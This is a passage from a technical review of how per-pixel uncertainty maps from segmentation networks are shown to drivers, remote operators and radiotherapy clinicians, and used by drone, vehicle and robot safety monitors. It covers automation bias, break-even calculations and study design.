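The tasks may account for much of the difference in response. A symbol that appears when the automation reaches its limits works like an alarm, and the driver only has to look up and take the wheel. A confidence value attached to a planned decision requires the driver to judge the plan, and a low value indicates that the plan is doubtful but not what to do instead. Jansen and colleagues suggest that the bars lowered trust because they gave no reason for the uncertainty. That may be right, but trust rose with the symbol, which gave no reason either. Trust is a poor measure of performance,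 since drivers responded sooner in both of the first two experiments even though trust rose in one and fell in the other.

A pixel map would show drivers where the problem is, but it could also take their eyes off the road. There is evidence of that risk from a simpler display. In a simulator study with 215 people, Gerber, Schroeter and colleagues (2024), in *An Eye Gaze Heatmap Analysis of Uncertainty Head-Up Display Designs*, showed drivers the car's changing uncertainty while they watched entertainment videos, and interrupted the videos from time to time for some groups. A summary by Seeing Machines (2026), a driver-monitoring company that took part in the research, reports that the interruptions helped people divide their attention better between the road and the video, especially when combined with the display. The continuous display on its own had negative effects because it appeared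 to distract drivers.

In another experiment, Kunze and colleagues avoided part of this problem by adding a vibrating seat and a strip of light at the edge of the driver's vision. Drivers could then keep more of their attention on the road than they could with a display in the instrument cluster. Neither device can show which part of the scene is uncertain, so the driver still has to search for the cause.

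### Remote operators

A remote operator sees the street or the disaster site only through a video link, which makes it harder to notice what the model has missed. Several experiments have shown operators segmentation or warnings, but none displayed per-pixel uncertainty.

Cohen, Borowsky and Lanir (2025), in *How different levels of semantic segmentation affect human perception of driving scenes*, wanted to reduce video delay. Replacing an object's pixels with one flat colour makes a video smaller and faster to send. Two user studies compared a realistic view with different amounts of segmentation, measuring hazard perception and situation awareness. When only selected types of object were coloured this way, people commonly did as well as with the realistic view, and sometimes better.

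This is encouraging for the display of labels, but it makes uncertainty more important. A passenger can compare the labels with the street outside, but a remote operator who sees flat colours in place of the video cannot. If the network labels a fallen cyclist as road, the operator will not see the cyclist. Partial segmentation is safer in this respect because the uncoloured parts still show the camera image.

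In *SEG-JPEG*, Donnelly, Anderson and colleagues (2026) built such a partial view for a small delivery vehicle in Oxford. The vehicle sends a heavily compressed greyscale picture in which three reserved shades stand for people, bicycles and vehicles, and the operator's computer turns those shades into red, green and blue. Over a poor mobile connection, half of the images reached the operator's screen within 198 milliseconds. The researchers measured delay and image quality but not driving performance. A fourth shade could mark uncertain regions while adding little data, though it would leave one fewer grey for the rest of the picture.

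Srinivasan, Tribulowski and Lindner (2024), in *Evaluation of Different HMIs to Improve Operator Hazard Perception and User Experience*, came closer to measuring detection. They seated 37 people in a remote-driving cockpit and showed them short films of real streets with no marks, with boxes around potential hazards, or with boxes and a warning sign. Participants found the task easier with boxes and were more likely to name the right hazard. The improvement in naming hazards came mainly from indirect signs of danger, such as an unattended pushchair that a child might run out from behind. However, six people found the boxes on such objects misleading, apparently because a parked pushchair did not look like a hazard to them.

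The analysis of correct answers was exploratory. The researchers chose the hazards that the boxes marked, so the result shows what an accurate cue can do. A network's uncertainty map would also mark harmless shadows and miss some of the pushchairs. The misunderstanding over the boxes would probably be worse with such a map, because it marks a region without naming the object or the danger.

Ruan, Ramesh and colleagues (2025) tested warnings about the whole scene on robot operators in *An Exploratory Study on Human-Robot Interaction using Semantics-based Situational Awareness*. They recruited 16 people to search a mock disaster site with a robot while solving puzzles, and analysed data from 14 of them. The robot could follow a set route by itself, or the operator could take control. In one of two five-minute trials, the screen also showed three scores from 0 to 1, for radiation, noise in the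 robot's laser scanner, and signs of human activity. A sound played when a score rose.

With the scores, operators switched modes sooner after the situation changed (p = 0.040), reported less workload (p = 0.007) and trusted their grasp of the scene more (p = 0.031). They did not find significantly more victims (p = 0.102), nor were they significantly better at the puzzles or at bringing the robot back in time. Ruan and colleagues compared 12 measures without correcting for the number of tests. A strict correction would require a p below about 0.004, and none of the results meets that threshold. The site layout also differed between the trials with scores and those without, and the sound may have sped up the switching as much as the numbers did.

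The scores describe the surroundings, not a network's confidence in its labels, so this too is only indirect evidence. *SPIRIT* (2026), a system for remote work with a flying robot arm, does show the operator the model's confidence, but as one value for the estimated position of an object. It also uses uncertainty to set how the operator and robot share control, so better results with the system would not show that seeing the value helped operators.

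A search found no experiments that tested a per-pixel uncertainty map with remote operators of vehicles or robots. It did not cover drone operators.

The most natural setting for such a test is perception modification, a form of remote assistance described in the *Survey on Teleoperation Concepts for Automated Vehicles* (2022). The car stops because it can't interpret something, perhaps a plastic bag in its lane, and the operator corrects what it has detected so that it can drive on by itself. This suits a per-pixel uncertainty map because the operator has time to look at a still image and has to judge one region of it. Researchers could count how often operators wrongly mark a real obstacle as safe to drive through, and how often they leave the car waiting behind a bag.

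Remote driving is a harder case because the uncertainty map has to keep up with the video. Donnelly and colleagues cite 300 milliseconds as the total delay beyond which a vehicle becomes increasingly difficult to control, and their video already has a delay of 198 milliseconds. Waiting for ten dropout passes of 20 milliseconds each would raise the delay to nearly 400 milliseconds, so the map would have to come from a single-pass method or lag behind the video.

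Experiments with real vehicles are feasible. In *Revisiting Direct Control* (2026), 18 people drove a car-sized vehicle remotely around an obstacle course with different views of the surroundings, while the researchers recorded driving time, collisions, deviation from the path and stopping accuracy. Researchers could use the same course to compare plain video with video plus an uncertainty map, if some of the obstacles were ones the segmentation network was known to miss.

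## Errors the map misses and how operators respond

An operator can learn from the blank, unflagged areas of an uncertainty map as well as the coloured ones. In the earlier example of a million pixels, 3 per cent of all pixels were wrong but only 1 per cent of the unflagged ones were, so an operator with little time has good reason to check unflagged areas less closely. But the operator may relax too much and miss errors they would have caught without the map.

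Automation bias is the tendency to follow an automated aid when it is wrong or silent. *Automation*, Skitka's report on experiments for NASA, divides it into two kinds of error. A commission error is following a false warning or instruction, such as redrawing a correct contour because the map is red there. An omission error is overlooking a problem because the aid did not detect it, such as approving a scan with a missed tumour because the map is blank.

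### When a map does more harm than good

Suppose an operator without a map finds 70 per cent of a model's failures. With a map, the operator finds 95 per cent of the failures it marks but only 30 per cent of those it leaves unmarked. If the map marks a share r of all failures, the operator finds

0.95r + 0.30(1 − r)

| Failures the map marks | Found with the map | Found without it |
|---|---|---|
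| 90% | 88.5% | 70% |
| 80% | 82% | 70% |
| 62% | 70% | 70% |
| 50% | 62.5% | 70% |

The break-even point is (0.70 − 0.30)/(0.95 − 0.30), or about 62 per cent. It depends heavily on how well the operator still searches the unmarked areas. If they find 50 per cent of the unmarked failures instead of 30, the break-even point drops to 44 per cent.

A map can also make the work less safe even when it helps the operator find more failures in total. Suppose it marks 80 of 100 failures, and the operator finds 20 more of the marked ones than before but eight fewer of the unmarked ones. The result is less safe if the 20 are slivers along an outline and the eight include a whole lesion.

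Evaluations without human readers cannot show this trade-off. Maganti and Gowda calculate how many errors a review would catch, assuming that reviewers can correct everything they receive. In the model above, that assumption would change the 95 and 30 per cent to 100 and 0.

### Which of these numbers have been measured

For segmentation, researchers have regularly measured only the share of errors that the uncertainty map marks, and they usually count wrong pixels rather than whole failures. Unaided detection rates are known for a few physicists who checked radiotherapy plans containing planted faults. None of the studies of clinicians, annotators or remote operators measured how many marked and how many unmarked failures people find with a per-pixel map. Kassem Sbeyti and colleagues measured average overlap and time, which do not separate marked failures from unmarked ones.

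The closest medical figures come from breast screening, where software marks places on X-rays that might be cancer. *Effects of incorrect computer-aided detection (CAD) output on human decision-making in mammography* (Alberdi, Povyakalo and colleagues, 2004) reports a study in which 20 readers saw 60 cases with the marks and 19 other readers saw the same cases without them. Half of the cases had cancer, including many chosen because the software had missed the cancer. Of these 30 cases, the software had marked 10 correctly, put marks only in the wrong place for 11, and left 9 unmarked.

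Readers with the software recalled 21 per cent of the unmarked cancers for further tests, compared with 46 per cent for readers without it. When six cancers that were probably invisible on the X-ray were excluded, the figures were 33 and 54 per cent. The table compares these results with those of Skitka's experiment, in which 80 students did a simulated flight-monitoring task, half of them with an aid that announced most events.

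| Share found | Model above | Breast screening | Flight monitoring |
|---|---|---|---|
| Marked, without the aid | 70% | 90% | 82% |
| Marked, with the aid | 95% | 81% | 94% |
| Unmarked, without the aid | 70% | 54% | 97% |
| Unmarked, with the aid | 30% | 33% | 59% |

In both experiments, people found far fewer of the unmarked problems when they had the aid. The gain on marked problems is less certain, because the screening readers did slightly worse on marked cancers with the software. That difference was not statistically significant, however, and the readers were not randomly assigned to the two groups.

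The experiments also show why the model should not use the same unaided detection rate for marked and unmarked errors. Cancers that the software missed were also harder for unaided readers to find. Where this holds, an unaided operator would have missed many of the unmarked errors anyway, so the map does less harm. More generally, the share of problems that an aid must mark to break even is the loss on unmarked problems divided by the sum of that loss and the gain on marked ones. For flight monitoring this gives about 75 per cent, although Skitka counted any response to an unannounced event as noticing it but required a correct response to announced ones. The aid announced 94 per cent of events, well above break-even, and students who had it did better overall, with 89 correct responses out of 100 compared with 84.

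The screening software's effect on readers also depended on the share of cancers it marked. In an earlier trial with 50 readers, it marked about 70 per cent of the cancers and made no significant difference to how many the readers recalled. In the later test, it marked a third, and readers who used it recalled 52 per cent of all cancers, compared with 68 per cent for those who didn't.

### Cues that point to the wrong object

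Augmented-reality headsets draw cues onto the wearer's view of the real world. Warden, Wickens and colleagues (2023), in *Fast, Accurate, but Sometimes Too-Compelling Support*, used one to test what happens when such a cue is wrong. Fifty-six students studied a picture of an object made of toy bricks, then looked for it among 48 similar objects around a room. They searched unaided or with one of three cues: an arrow pointing at the object, a small map of the room with the object highlighted, or an icon showing what the object looked like but not where it was.

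Half of the participants received only correct cues. The other half knew that cues might be wrong, and two of their 12 cues of each type (17 per cent) were. On those trials, a lookalike replaced the target in the room. The arrow and the map indicated the lookalike, and the correct response was to report that the target was absent.

| Cue | Accuracy when the cue was right | Accuracy when it was wrong |
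|---|---|---|
| Arrow | 89% | 13% |
| Icon | 80% | 43% |

Without a cue, participants were right about 65 per cent of the time. When the cue was wrong, they did almost exactly as badly with the small map as with the arrow. The arrow saved about ten seconds per search, whereas people were slower with the icon than with no cue. Participants hesitated over wrong cues, so they were not following them entirely blindly.

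Despite the collapse in accuracy when the cue was wrong, the arrow still gave slightly better accuracy overall, at about 76 per cent compared with 74 for the icon. If people's behaviour stayed the same, the icon would become more accurate than the arrow once 23 per cent of cues were wrong, and the arrow would be worse than no cue at 32 per cent. Behaviour would probably change, because people rely less on aids that fail often.

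Warden and colleagues conclude that the most effective cue produced the most automation bias. The comparison with the icon is not quite fair, though, because the icon still showed the true target on trials where the cue was wrong. Participants could check the lookalike against it, while those with the arrow had to rely on memory. The unaided 65 per cent is also an inexact baseline, since it is not broken down by whether the target was in the room.

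An uncertainty map is more like the arrow than the icon, because it shows where to look but not what a correct label would look like. The wrong trials tested false marks, so they did not directly test how people respond to unmarked errors. On that question, Warden and colleagues cite earlier military experiments in which headset cues made people less likely to detect uncued threats in the scene.

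Specialists also follow false marks. In *Human–AI interaction in a cancer-enriched double-reading breast screening cohort*, second readers corrected 63 per cent of the AI's false marks on large harmless calcium deposits but only 21 per cent of those on benign masses. Operators may therefore reject false marks on familiar, harmless features but follow them where the image is ambiguous.

### Automatic contours that clinicians stop correcting

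In radiotherapy, the clinician sees a finished contour before judging the scan. The Royal College of Radiologists' *Guidance on auto-contouring in radiotherapy* (2024) warns that automatic contours tend to have smooth edges and plausible shapes, which makes some errors hard to see.

Guberina, Khouya and colleagues (2026), in *Do AI-based contouring algorithms influence physicians in the online adaptive radiotherapy*, measured how far clinicians correct such errors. Thirteen physicians adjusted bladder-cancer contours that different algorithms had carried over from an earlier scan of the same patient. The researchers compared the results at 13 places where two of the algorithms disagreed by more than 5 mm and nearby landmarks showed the right position. In 151 of 169 comparisons, the contour that started out worse remained worse after correction. On average, about 70 per cent of the original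 error remained, with individual physicians leaving between 43 per cent and all of it.

No uncertainty map was involved, so the result shows how the contour itself influences clinicians. It also shows a simplification in the break-even model, which counts a failure as either found or missed, although a clinician can notice a fault and move the contour only part of the way.

Doolan and colleagues' pilot in Cyprus tested whether a clinic could detect automation bias during everyday work. Monitoring software measured the difference between each automatic contour, as first created, and the final contour once the treatment plan was complete. Radiographers edited the contours of most organs less in routine use than when the clinic first evaluated the contouring software. For the brain, only one of the four radiographers still corrected as much as before.

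The pilot had no independent reference contours, so less editing does not prove that errors went uncorrected. One radiographer edited much more after feedback, but some of those edits may have been unnecessary. The pilot does show that a clinic can detect changes in each person's editing without interrupting anyone's work.

Other monitoring has the same limit. Nealon and Han report that editing declined over time in 27 of 150 control charts for five staff members, "possibly corresponding to automation bias". *ESR Essentials*, a set of recommendations for radiologists, treats a rising Dice score between automatic and final contours, together with falling correction time, as a warning sign. But an uncertainty map that correctly discouraged needless edits would also raise the Dice score and reduce correction time.

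Clinicians who correct automatic contours can also agree more closely without being more accurate. In *Clinical validation of AI‐assisted contouring in prostate radiation therapy treatment planning* (Arjmandi, Sebzari and colleagues, 2025), the Dice between two oncologists' prostate contours was 0.89 when they corrected automatic contours, compared with 0.78 for contours drawn from scratch. But the corrected contours were generally no closer to an expert consensus than the hand-drawn ones. Both oncologists had started from the same automatic contour, which is enough to explain the agreement.

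The harm to patients may be small in some settings. *Human factors in the clinical implementation of deep learning* found that automatic contouring changed how planners worked, but a review of the contours identified only four deviating slices, all graded as having low potential significance.

### Training, a first look without the map, and warnings

The Royal College of Radiologists lists training, checklists and displaying the AI's uncertainty as ways to reduce automation bias. An uncertainty map may well make clinicians more sceptical of the contour in coloured areas, but it could also make them less sceptical in blank ones, so displaying uncertainty needs safeguards too.

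Training has worked better against false marks than against missing ones. In Skitka's second experiment, with 144 students, some were taught about both forms of automation bias beforehand. They followed an average of 2.6 of six false instructions, compared with 3.8 for those given ordinary training, but overlooked just as many unannounced events. Neither adding the word "Verify" to each instruction nor having a second person help monitor made a difference.

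The choice of training examples may also affect how readily operators correct errors. *In Automation We Trust* (Iuzzolino, Umada and colleagues, 2020) found that people who had practised only on images an algorithm was confident about later changed fewer of its labels. Operators who train on a vendor's cleanest scans might also become less likely to make changes, so they should see examples during training of confident errors that the uncertainty map leaves blank.

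A more promising remedy is to delay the map. In *The optimal use of computer aided detection to find low prevalence cancers* (Kunar, 2022), students searched breast X-rays for cancers with the help of computer marks that were sometimes wrong or missing. They missed fewer cancers when the marks appeared only after a first search than when the marks were there from the start, and raised no more false alarms. When students could choose whether to see the marks, they chose to in only 34 per cent of trials, so the map has to appear automatically after the delay.

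Kunar also reports an objection from eye-tracking research by Du-Crow and colleagues, in which people who knew that marks would follow searched less of the image on their first look than people who expected none, as if relying on the software to catch what they missed. Asking the operator to record a judgement before the map appears might counter this, but Kunar's experiment did not test that step separately.

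The evidence on warnings is mixed. Kunar and Watson (2023), in *Framing the fallibility of Computer-Aided Detection aids cancer detection*, told people that the computer's marks could cause them to miss a cancer. A mild warning had no effect. A stronger warning, with explicit instructions about ignoring the marks, reduced both misses and false alarms when half of the images contained a mass. When only a tenth contained one, which is closer to real screening, it reduced false alarms but not misses.

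Neither warning gave a miss rate, so the effect of stating one is unknown. Skitka's results suggest that a number alone would not be enough. The students knew the aid could fail, and guessed that it announced 81 per cent of events when it announced 94 per cent. They still overlooked 41 per cent of the events it missed. It might be more useful to tell operators what kind of failure to expect, for example that the map has often stayed blank over small second tumours.

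More precise marks can sometimes help operators. *Can incorrect artificial intelligence (AI) results impact radiologists*, a pilot study using deliberately wrong AI results for chest X-rays, found that radiologists missed 20.7 per cent of cancers when the AI drew boxes around suspicious regions and 33.0 per cent when it did not. The researchers suggest that the boxes saved effort on some images, leaving radiologists more effort for the others.

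### How to test a display fairly

A fair test needs failures that the map marks and failures that it leaves blank, as well as correct segmentations of both kinds. Each combination has its own result:

| | Map marks the place | Map is blank there |
|---|---|---|
| **Segmentation wrong** | Share of marked failures found | Share of unmarked failures found |
| **Segmentation right** | Needless edits that follow a false mark | Needless edits elsewhere |

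The failures should be errors the model actually made, paired with the maps it produced alongside them. If a researcher deletes part of a good contour by hand, the map will not match the one the model would have produced if it had made that error itself. Guberina and colleagues therefore used errors from working algorithms, and they selected places where landmarks showed the correct answer.

Every participant should work on some cases with the map and others without it, and the researchers should rotate which cases get the map. Guberina and colleagues randomised the sequence over three sessions, hid which algorithm had drawn each contour, and balanced how often each algorithm followed another. They found no significant evidence that earlier sessions had affected later ones.

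A third condition should show a sham map, such as a band of colour along every predicted outline. This looks like an ordinary uncertainty map but gives no information about which outlines are wrong. If people do as well with the sham as with the real map, the benefit comes from having any colour on the scan, or from being told to check carefully. Participants can't be told which map they have, so the researchers should use past cases and explain the deception afterwards.

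The size of the test depends largely on how many unmarked failures it must include. To have an 80 per cent chance of detecting a fall from 70 to 55 per cent in the share of unmarked failures that participants find, researchers need about 160 judgements of such failures per condition, and more if participants differ widely. If the map marks 80 per cent of failures, a natural sample would need about 800 judgements of failures to include 160 of unmarked ones. Researchers can add extra unmarked failures instead, but participants who notice may stop trusting the map, though some readers in the study by Alberdi and colleagues did not notice that the software was missing two thirds of the cancers.

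Failures will also be more common in the test than at work, and people are more alert when failures are common. In an experiment that Kunar describes, people missed 7 per cent of targets when half of the images contained a target and 30 per cent when only one in a hundred did. At least part of the test should therefore include long runs of segmentations without failures.

Studies need to report hits and false alarms separately, not as a single accuracy figure, because a display can change how readily people act without improving their judgement. Readers with the screening software recalled fewer cancers. They also recalled slightly fewer healthy women, 10 per cent compared with 14 per cent without it, but that difference was not significant. The shares of marked and unmarked failures that operators find can then go into the break-even formula, along with the share of failures that the map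 marks on local images.

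## Use in safety-critical systems

Software can use an uncertainty map without displaying it to anyone. It can stop or divert a machine when the uncertainty passes a limit, or plan a route that avoids ground where the uncertainty is high. In other systems, a person reads the map and decides what to do. The time available to act also differs between these uses.

| Role of the uncertainty | Example | Who acts | Time available |
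|---|---|---|---|
| Monitor that triggers a fallback | Emergency landing of a drone | Software | Seconds |
| Input to planning | Robot crossing rough terrain | Software, which can revise the route | As long as the robot can safely slow down or stop |
| Information for a person | Contours for radiotherapy | Clinician | Minutes, with the patient on the treatment table |

### Emergency landing of drones

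*Certifying Emergency Landing for Safe Urban UAV* (Guerin, Delmas and Guiochet, 2021) analyses the risks of a 7 kg drone that delivers defibrillators in a city. If the drone fell from its flying height of about 120 metres, it would hit the ground after five seconds at 48.5 metres per second. A parachute would greatly reduce the danger to people below, but a drone that drifts onto a busy road can still cause a fatal crash. A drone that has lost its navigation but can still steer should therefore fly to an area away from roads before it opens the parachute.

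In their design, a segmentation network proposes a landing zone from the camera image, and a monitor checks that zone by running the same network ten times with Monte Carlo dropout. A decision module then lands the drone, asks for another zone or ends the flight. The monitor accepts a pixel only if

μ + 3σ ≤ 0.125

for each of the three classes that make up a busy road (road, parked cars and moving cars). Here μ is the average probability of the class over the passes and σ is its standard deviation. The network has eight classes, so 0.125 is the probability that a random guess would give. A pixel with μ = 0.05 passes if σ is 0.02, because the sum is 0.11, and fails if σ is 0.03. A road that every pass misses still gets through.

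Checking a whole image took over a minute, and a patch of 1,024 by 1,024 pixels took just under five seconds. The monitor therefore checks only the proposed zone, and the design works only while the drone can stay in the air. In a first trial on two images, the monitor flagged much of the road that the network had missed in a sunset photograph, but it also missed many regions that contained roads.

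A year later, the same team measured the monitor's performance in *Evaluation of Runtime Monitoring for UAV Emergency Landing* (Guerin, Delmas and Guiochet, 2022), using 70 drone photographs of cities, first unaltered and then with artificial faults such as fog. The network proposed landing zones from a reduced-resolution version of each photograph. The simplest monitor ran the network again on each zone at full resolution, without dropout. Another version added ten passes with dropout.

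| Photographs | Monitor | Unsafe zones rejected | Safe zones rejected | Added time per image |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unaltered | Full resolution | 81.6% | 10.5% | 2.1 s |
| Unaltered | Full resolution and dropout | 81.6% | 10.7% | 34.5 s |
| Fog | Full resolution | 65.7% | 20.0% | 0.5 s |
| Fog | Full resolution and dropout | 65.7% | 20.3% | 28.9 s |
| Motion blur | Full resolution | 94.1% | 50.5% | 0.6 s |
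| Motion blur | Full resolution and dropout | 94.1% | 50.5% | 33.4 s |

Dropout added about half a minute and detected no additional unsafe zones in these three conditions. Guerin and colleagues suspect that two dropout layers were too few, which fits Maganti and Gowda's finding that the placement of such layers matters. The second look at full resolution probably helped because it added details missing from the reduced image, whereas further dropout passes reprocess the same pixels.

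The study also scored the danger of the landing zone that the whole system finally chose. An additional rule rejected zones where the network was uncertain between a dangerous class and a harmless one. On unaltered photographs, the rule raised the share of unsafe zones rejected from 81.6 to 89.6 per cent, but the monitor's contribution to safety fell from 0.144 to 0.122, on a scale where 1 is the largest possible improvement. Choosing the monitor by its detection rate would therefore have produced the less safe system. The rule also rejected more safe zones, and a drone that runs out of acceptable zones has to open its parachute wherever it is.

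Later designs have added simpler safeguards. *Vision-Based Risk Aware Emergency Landing for UAVs in Complex Urban Environments* (2025) counts a landing as successful only if the landing area contains no high-risk pixels. *Evidence-Based Landing Site Selection and Vison-Based Landing for UAVs in Unstructured Environments* (2026) combines evidence from successive frames and rules out any area smaller than the drone's minimum landing radius. Combining frames removes brief errors, such as those caused by vibration, but not errors that recur in every frame, because evidence for the wrong answer accumulates too.

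### Fallbacks in automated driving

A car in traffic cannot hover while a monitor makes up its mind. Besnier, Picard and Briot (2021), in *Learning Uncertainty for Safety-Oriented Semantic Segmentation in Autonomous Driving*, proposed interrupting the automated process and starting a fallback, such as human intervention, whenever the system could not guarantee a target accuracy. Fifty dropout passes were too slow for this, so they trained a second network, the observer, to run alongside the first. Where the segmentation network's output stays close to the average of its dropout passes, the observer learns to copy it. Elsewhere it learns to produce something different. The uncertainty at a pixel is

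u = Σ y(c) ln( y(c)/o(c) )

where y(c) is the segmentation network's probability for class c and o(c) is the observer's. If both give road 0.9 and pavement 0.1, u is zero. If the observer reverses the two probabilities, u is 1.76.

They measured roughly what share of pixels the system could accept while 95 per cent of the accepted labels were correct. On ordinary CamVid street scenes this was 88.2 per cent with 50 dropout passes, 87.3 with the observer and 81.0 with softmax confidence. The observer ran 20 times as fast as the dropout passes. The researchers then added artificial sun glare to the images:

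| Method | Share accepted under glare |
|---|---|
| Softmax confidence | 1.0% |
| Dropout, 50 passes | 0.1% |
| Test-time augmentation, 50 versions | 44.7% |
| Observer trained on other artificial faults | 46.7% |
| Observer trained on glare | 68.4% |

Dropout failed almost completely because the pixels it ranked as most certain included so many errors that the system could accept very little of the image. Besnier and colleagues attribute this to dropout's inability to capture aleatoric uncertainty. The passes may also have agreed on wrong labels, since they all processed the same glare. The observer had a large advantage only when it was trained on the same fault used in the test. Vehicles will eventually meet faults that nobody thought to simulate, and when the observer was trained on faults other than the one tested, it was only two points ahead of augmentation, though Besnier and colleagues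 call this a large margin.

Several groups have since developed the idea. Besnier, Bursuc and colleagues (2021), in *Triggering Failures*, detected unfamiliar objects with an observer that examines the whole segmentation network instead of only its output. *Learning to Generate Training Datasets for Robust Semantic Segmentation* (2023) trained the same kind of observer on generated images of outliers and got better results on most measures than with the original training. In *Connected Dependability Cage* (2026), when the monitor finds objects unlike the training data, the vehicle switches to a separate perception system that uses no AI, so it doesn't depend on a driver who may be looking elsewhere.

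The fallback can itself be dangerous. The review *Contingency Planning for Safety-Critical Autonomous Vehicles* (2026) describes fallbacks that must bring the vehicle to a "minimal risk condition" within a finite time, for example by stopping on the hard shoulder. It warns that the manoeuvre might cause a collision if other road users don't behave as expected. Each false alarm from an uncertainty monitor therefore carries some risk, which a count of missed errors doesn't measure.

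### Passing uncertainty on to the planner

A monitor reduces the network's uncertainty estimates to one decision. In 2017, McAllister, Gal and colleagues argued in *Concrete Problems for Autonomous Vehicle Safety* for passing the uncertainty through the whole driving system instead. Driving software commonly has a perception stage that describes the scene, a prediction stage that estimates where others will go, and a decision stage that chooses what the car does. If perception passes on only its most likely label, the later stages treat that label as certain even when it isn't.

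In one example, an oncoming car is about to turn across an automated car's path. The perception stage detects the oncoming car but misses its flashing indicator and its position in the turning lane. If perception outputs only fixed labels, the later stages predict that the oncoming car will go straight on. If it outputs probabilities, it may make the same mistake, but the prediction stage can still calculate the chance of a turn, and the automated car can slow down in time.

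Passing uncertainty forward helps only if the first stage reports some. As an invented example, suppose that needless braking carries a loss of 1 and a crash a loss of 1,000. If the system gives the turn a probability of 0.05, driving on has an expected loss of 50, so the car brakes. If an overconfident network makes the probability 0.0005, the expected loss is 0.5 and the car drives on. McAllister and colleagues wanted every stage to accept and produce probability distributions, but acknowledged that errors from the necessary approximations could build up from stage to stage.

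Researchers have taken up parts of this proposal, but the industry apparently has not adopted it widely. *The Impact of Class Uncertainty Propagation in Perception-Based Motion Planning* (Shah, Ivanovic and colleagues, 2026), which McAllister co-wrote, states that most automated vehicles operate without capturing this uncertainty. *SUPER-AD* (2025) describes a similar gap in research, where several planners now use uncertainty but overlook the uncertainty in perception.

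Shah and colleagues compared two nearly identical prediction models, only one of which received class probabilities for each road user. On data that included these probabilities, the best of five three-second forecasts was off by an average of 0.63 metres for the model that received them and 0.72 metres for the other. They also report better driving in a simulation where each decision affected what happened next, but they describe the dataset behind it as lacking class uncertainty, so it is unclear how much of the improvement came from uncertainty in the planner's inputs. The class probabilities were also for whole road users, not individual pixels.

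*Does Knowledge About Perceptual Uncertainty Help an Agent in Automated Driving?* (Grabowsky, Mütze and colleagues, 2025) describes programs that learned by trial and error to drive 150 metres along a simulated street as fast as possible without a collision. Their input was a segmentation map of the street from above, and the researchers sometimes deleted other vehicles from it. A program trained only on correct maps always hit the vehicle in front when that vehicle was missing from the map. One trained on faulty maps without any warning drove defensively, keeping its distance and braking often. A third received a code for the current fault, and it braked less and followed more closely, particularly when the map was correct.

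This is weaker evidence for uncertainty maps than it first appears, because the code identified exactly which vehicles were missing and so effectively gave the program their locations, which no real network could do. Even with this information, the program completed the route in only a third of the tests with changing faults.

### Terrain for ground robots

Uncertainty is easier to act on in off-road robots, because a robot can often stop and observe the ground again from closer up when its segmentation is uncertain. Traversability is the ability of a particular robot to cross a particular piece of ground. *Tele-Traversability*, a survey by Feng, Chen and colleagues (2026), describes planners that rule out any ground beyond the robot's limits, others that assign a continuous cost, and others that estimate the risk of rare but serious events such as rolling over.

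Suppose a shortcut crosses six patches of ground, and the network gives each a 0.95 probability of being grass and 0.05 of being water. A longer route is certainly gravel. A planner that uses only the labels takes the shortcut, but one that uses the probabilities must calculate the risk of meeting water somewhere along it. The map alone isn't enough for this, because it doesn't show whether the patches are independent. If they are, the risk is 1 − 0.95⁶, or 26 per cent. If they are one surface, all grass or all water, the risk is 5 per cent. A robot allowed a 10 per cent risk should take the shortcut only in the second case.

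Individual samples from an ensemble or from dropout show whether uncertain patches change together, because each sample labels the whole scene at once. Averaging the samples into a per-pixel map removes this information, so a planner that can use the samples should receive them, or at least a risk computed from them for each route.

Uncertainty estimates can also fluctuate too much for a machine to act on. In the master's thesis *Hybrid Semantic Mapping for Autonomous Off-Road Driving*, Bos (2022) trained separate segmentation networks for different surroundings, such as forest and city. For each video frame, the system used the network with the lowest dropout uncertainty. It switched networks 110 times over 432 frames of a city drive, compared with 14 times when it used the network whose companion model could best reconstruct the image.

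Yet for every network, images with higher dropout uncertainty tended to have lower IoU, while reconstruction error showed no such relation. Selecting a network by reconstruction error still identified the right one with a precision of 99.3 per cent. An uncertainty score that ranks one network's images well may therefore be unsuitable for comparing networks, because its values can differ between them for reasons unrelated to accuracy.

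When someone drives the robot remotely, the two may judge the same ground differently. The robot measures it directly, and the operator sees a delayed and incomplete picture. Feng and colleagues propose measuring how closely their limits agree:

agreement = max(0, 1 − |h − r|/Δ)

where h and r are the highest risks that the human and the robot would accept, and Δ is the range of the scale. If the operator accepts a risk of 0.1, the robot accepts 0.3 and the scale runs from 0 to 1, agreement is 0.8. The measure is preliminary, and high agreement is no proof of safety, since both could accept too much risk.

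### Radiotherapy while the patient waits

In online adaptive radiotherapy, staff take a new scan at each session and adapt the treatment to the patient's anatomy that day. Uppsala University Hospital in Sweden has done this since 2019 with a machine that combines an MRI scanner and a radiation source. The patient stays in the treatment position while a clinician checks and corrects the contours and the team updates the plan. The clinician has minutes instead of seconds, but needless checks prompted by an uncertainty map prolong the patient's wait.

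*Enhancing online adaptive radiotherapy with uncertainty based segmentation error and out-of-distribution detection* tested whether dropout could guide that check. The researchers trained a network on scans from 26 prostate cancer patients and tested it on 65 scans from 10 others, with 50 passes per scan. The Dice score was 85.7 per cent for the prostate, 94.8 for the bladder and 86.6 for the rectum. At least 70 per cent of the wrong pixels had an entropy above 0.10, and at least 97 per cent of the correct ones had an entropy of 0.05 or less.

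The study used much higher cutoffs, from 0.30 to 0.36, to separate certain from uncertain pixels. It computed entropy for one structure at a time, as −p ln p, where p is the probability of that structure. This quantity peaks at 0.368, when p is also 0.368, so it treats the two sides of a boundary differently. At a cutoff of 0.30, a pixel with p = 0.35 for the prostate counts as uncertain (0.367), but one with p = 0.65 counts as certain (0.280), although the two predictions are equally uncertain if background is the only alternative. The rule therefore flags tissue that the network may have missed more readily than tissue it may have wrongly included. That might suit a tumour, where missing tissue is the more serious error, but the study doesn't present it as a deliberate choice.

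The proposed display uses the two darkest of four shades for uncertain pixels, one for those inside the predicted structure and another for those outside it. A clinician could see at a glance whether the likely mistake is an extra piece or a missing one. No clinicians tested the display. The researchers leave the question of whether highlighting speeds up correction to a later study, and the experiments in Lund and on rectal cancer give little reason to assume it will.

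The study also tested an automatic check of the whole scan. Ten healthy volunteers had undergone a different type of MRI, on which Dice fell to 64.6 per cent for the prostate and 63.7 per cent for the rectum. Average mutual information separated all ten of these scans from the patients' scans. The hospital could use such a score to decide when to withhold automatic contours from clinicians.

The perfect separation is less impressive than it looks, because the volunteers' scans differed in contrast from the patients' scans. The volunteers' bladders were also less full than those of the patients, who had followed a drinking schedule. Scan files normally record the type of scan, so simple software could catch this mix-up without a neural network. A more demanding test would use the right type of scan from a patient with unusual anatomy.

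### What a safety argument needs from a monitor

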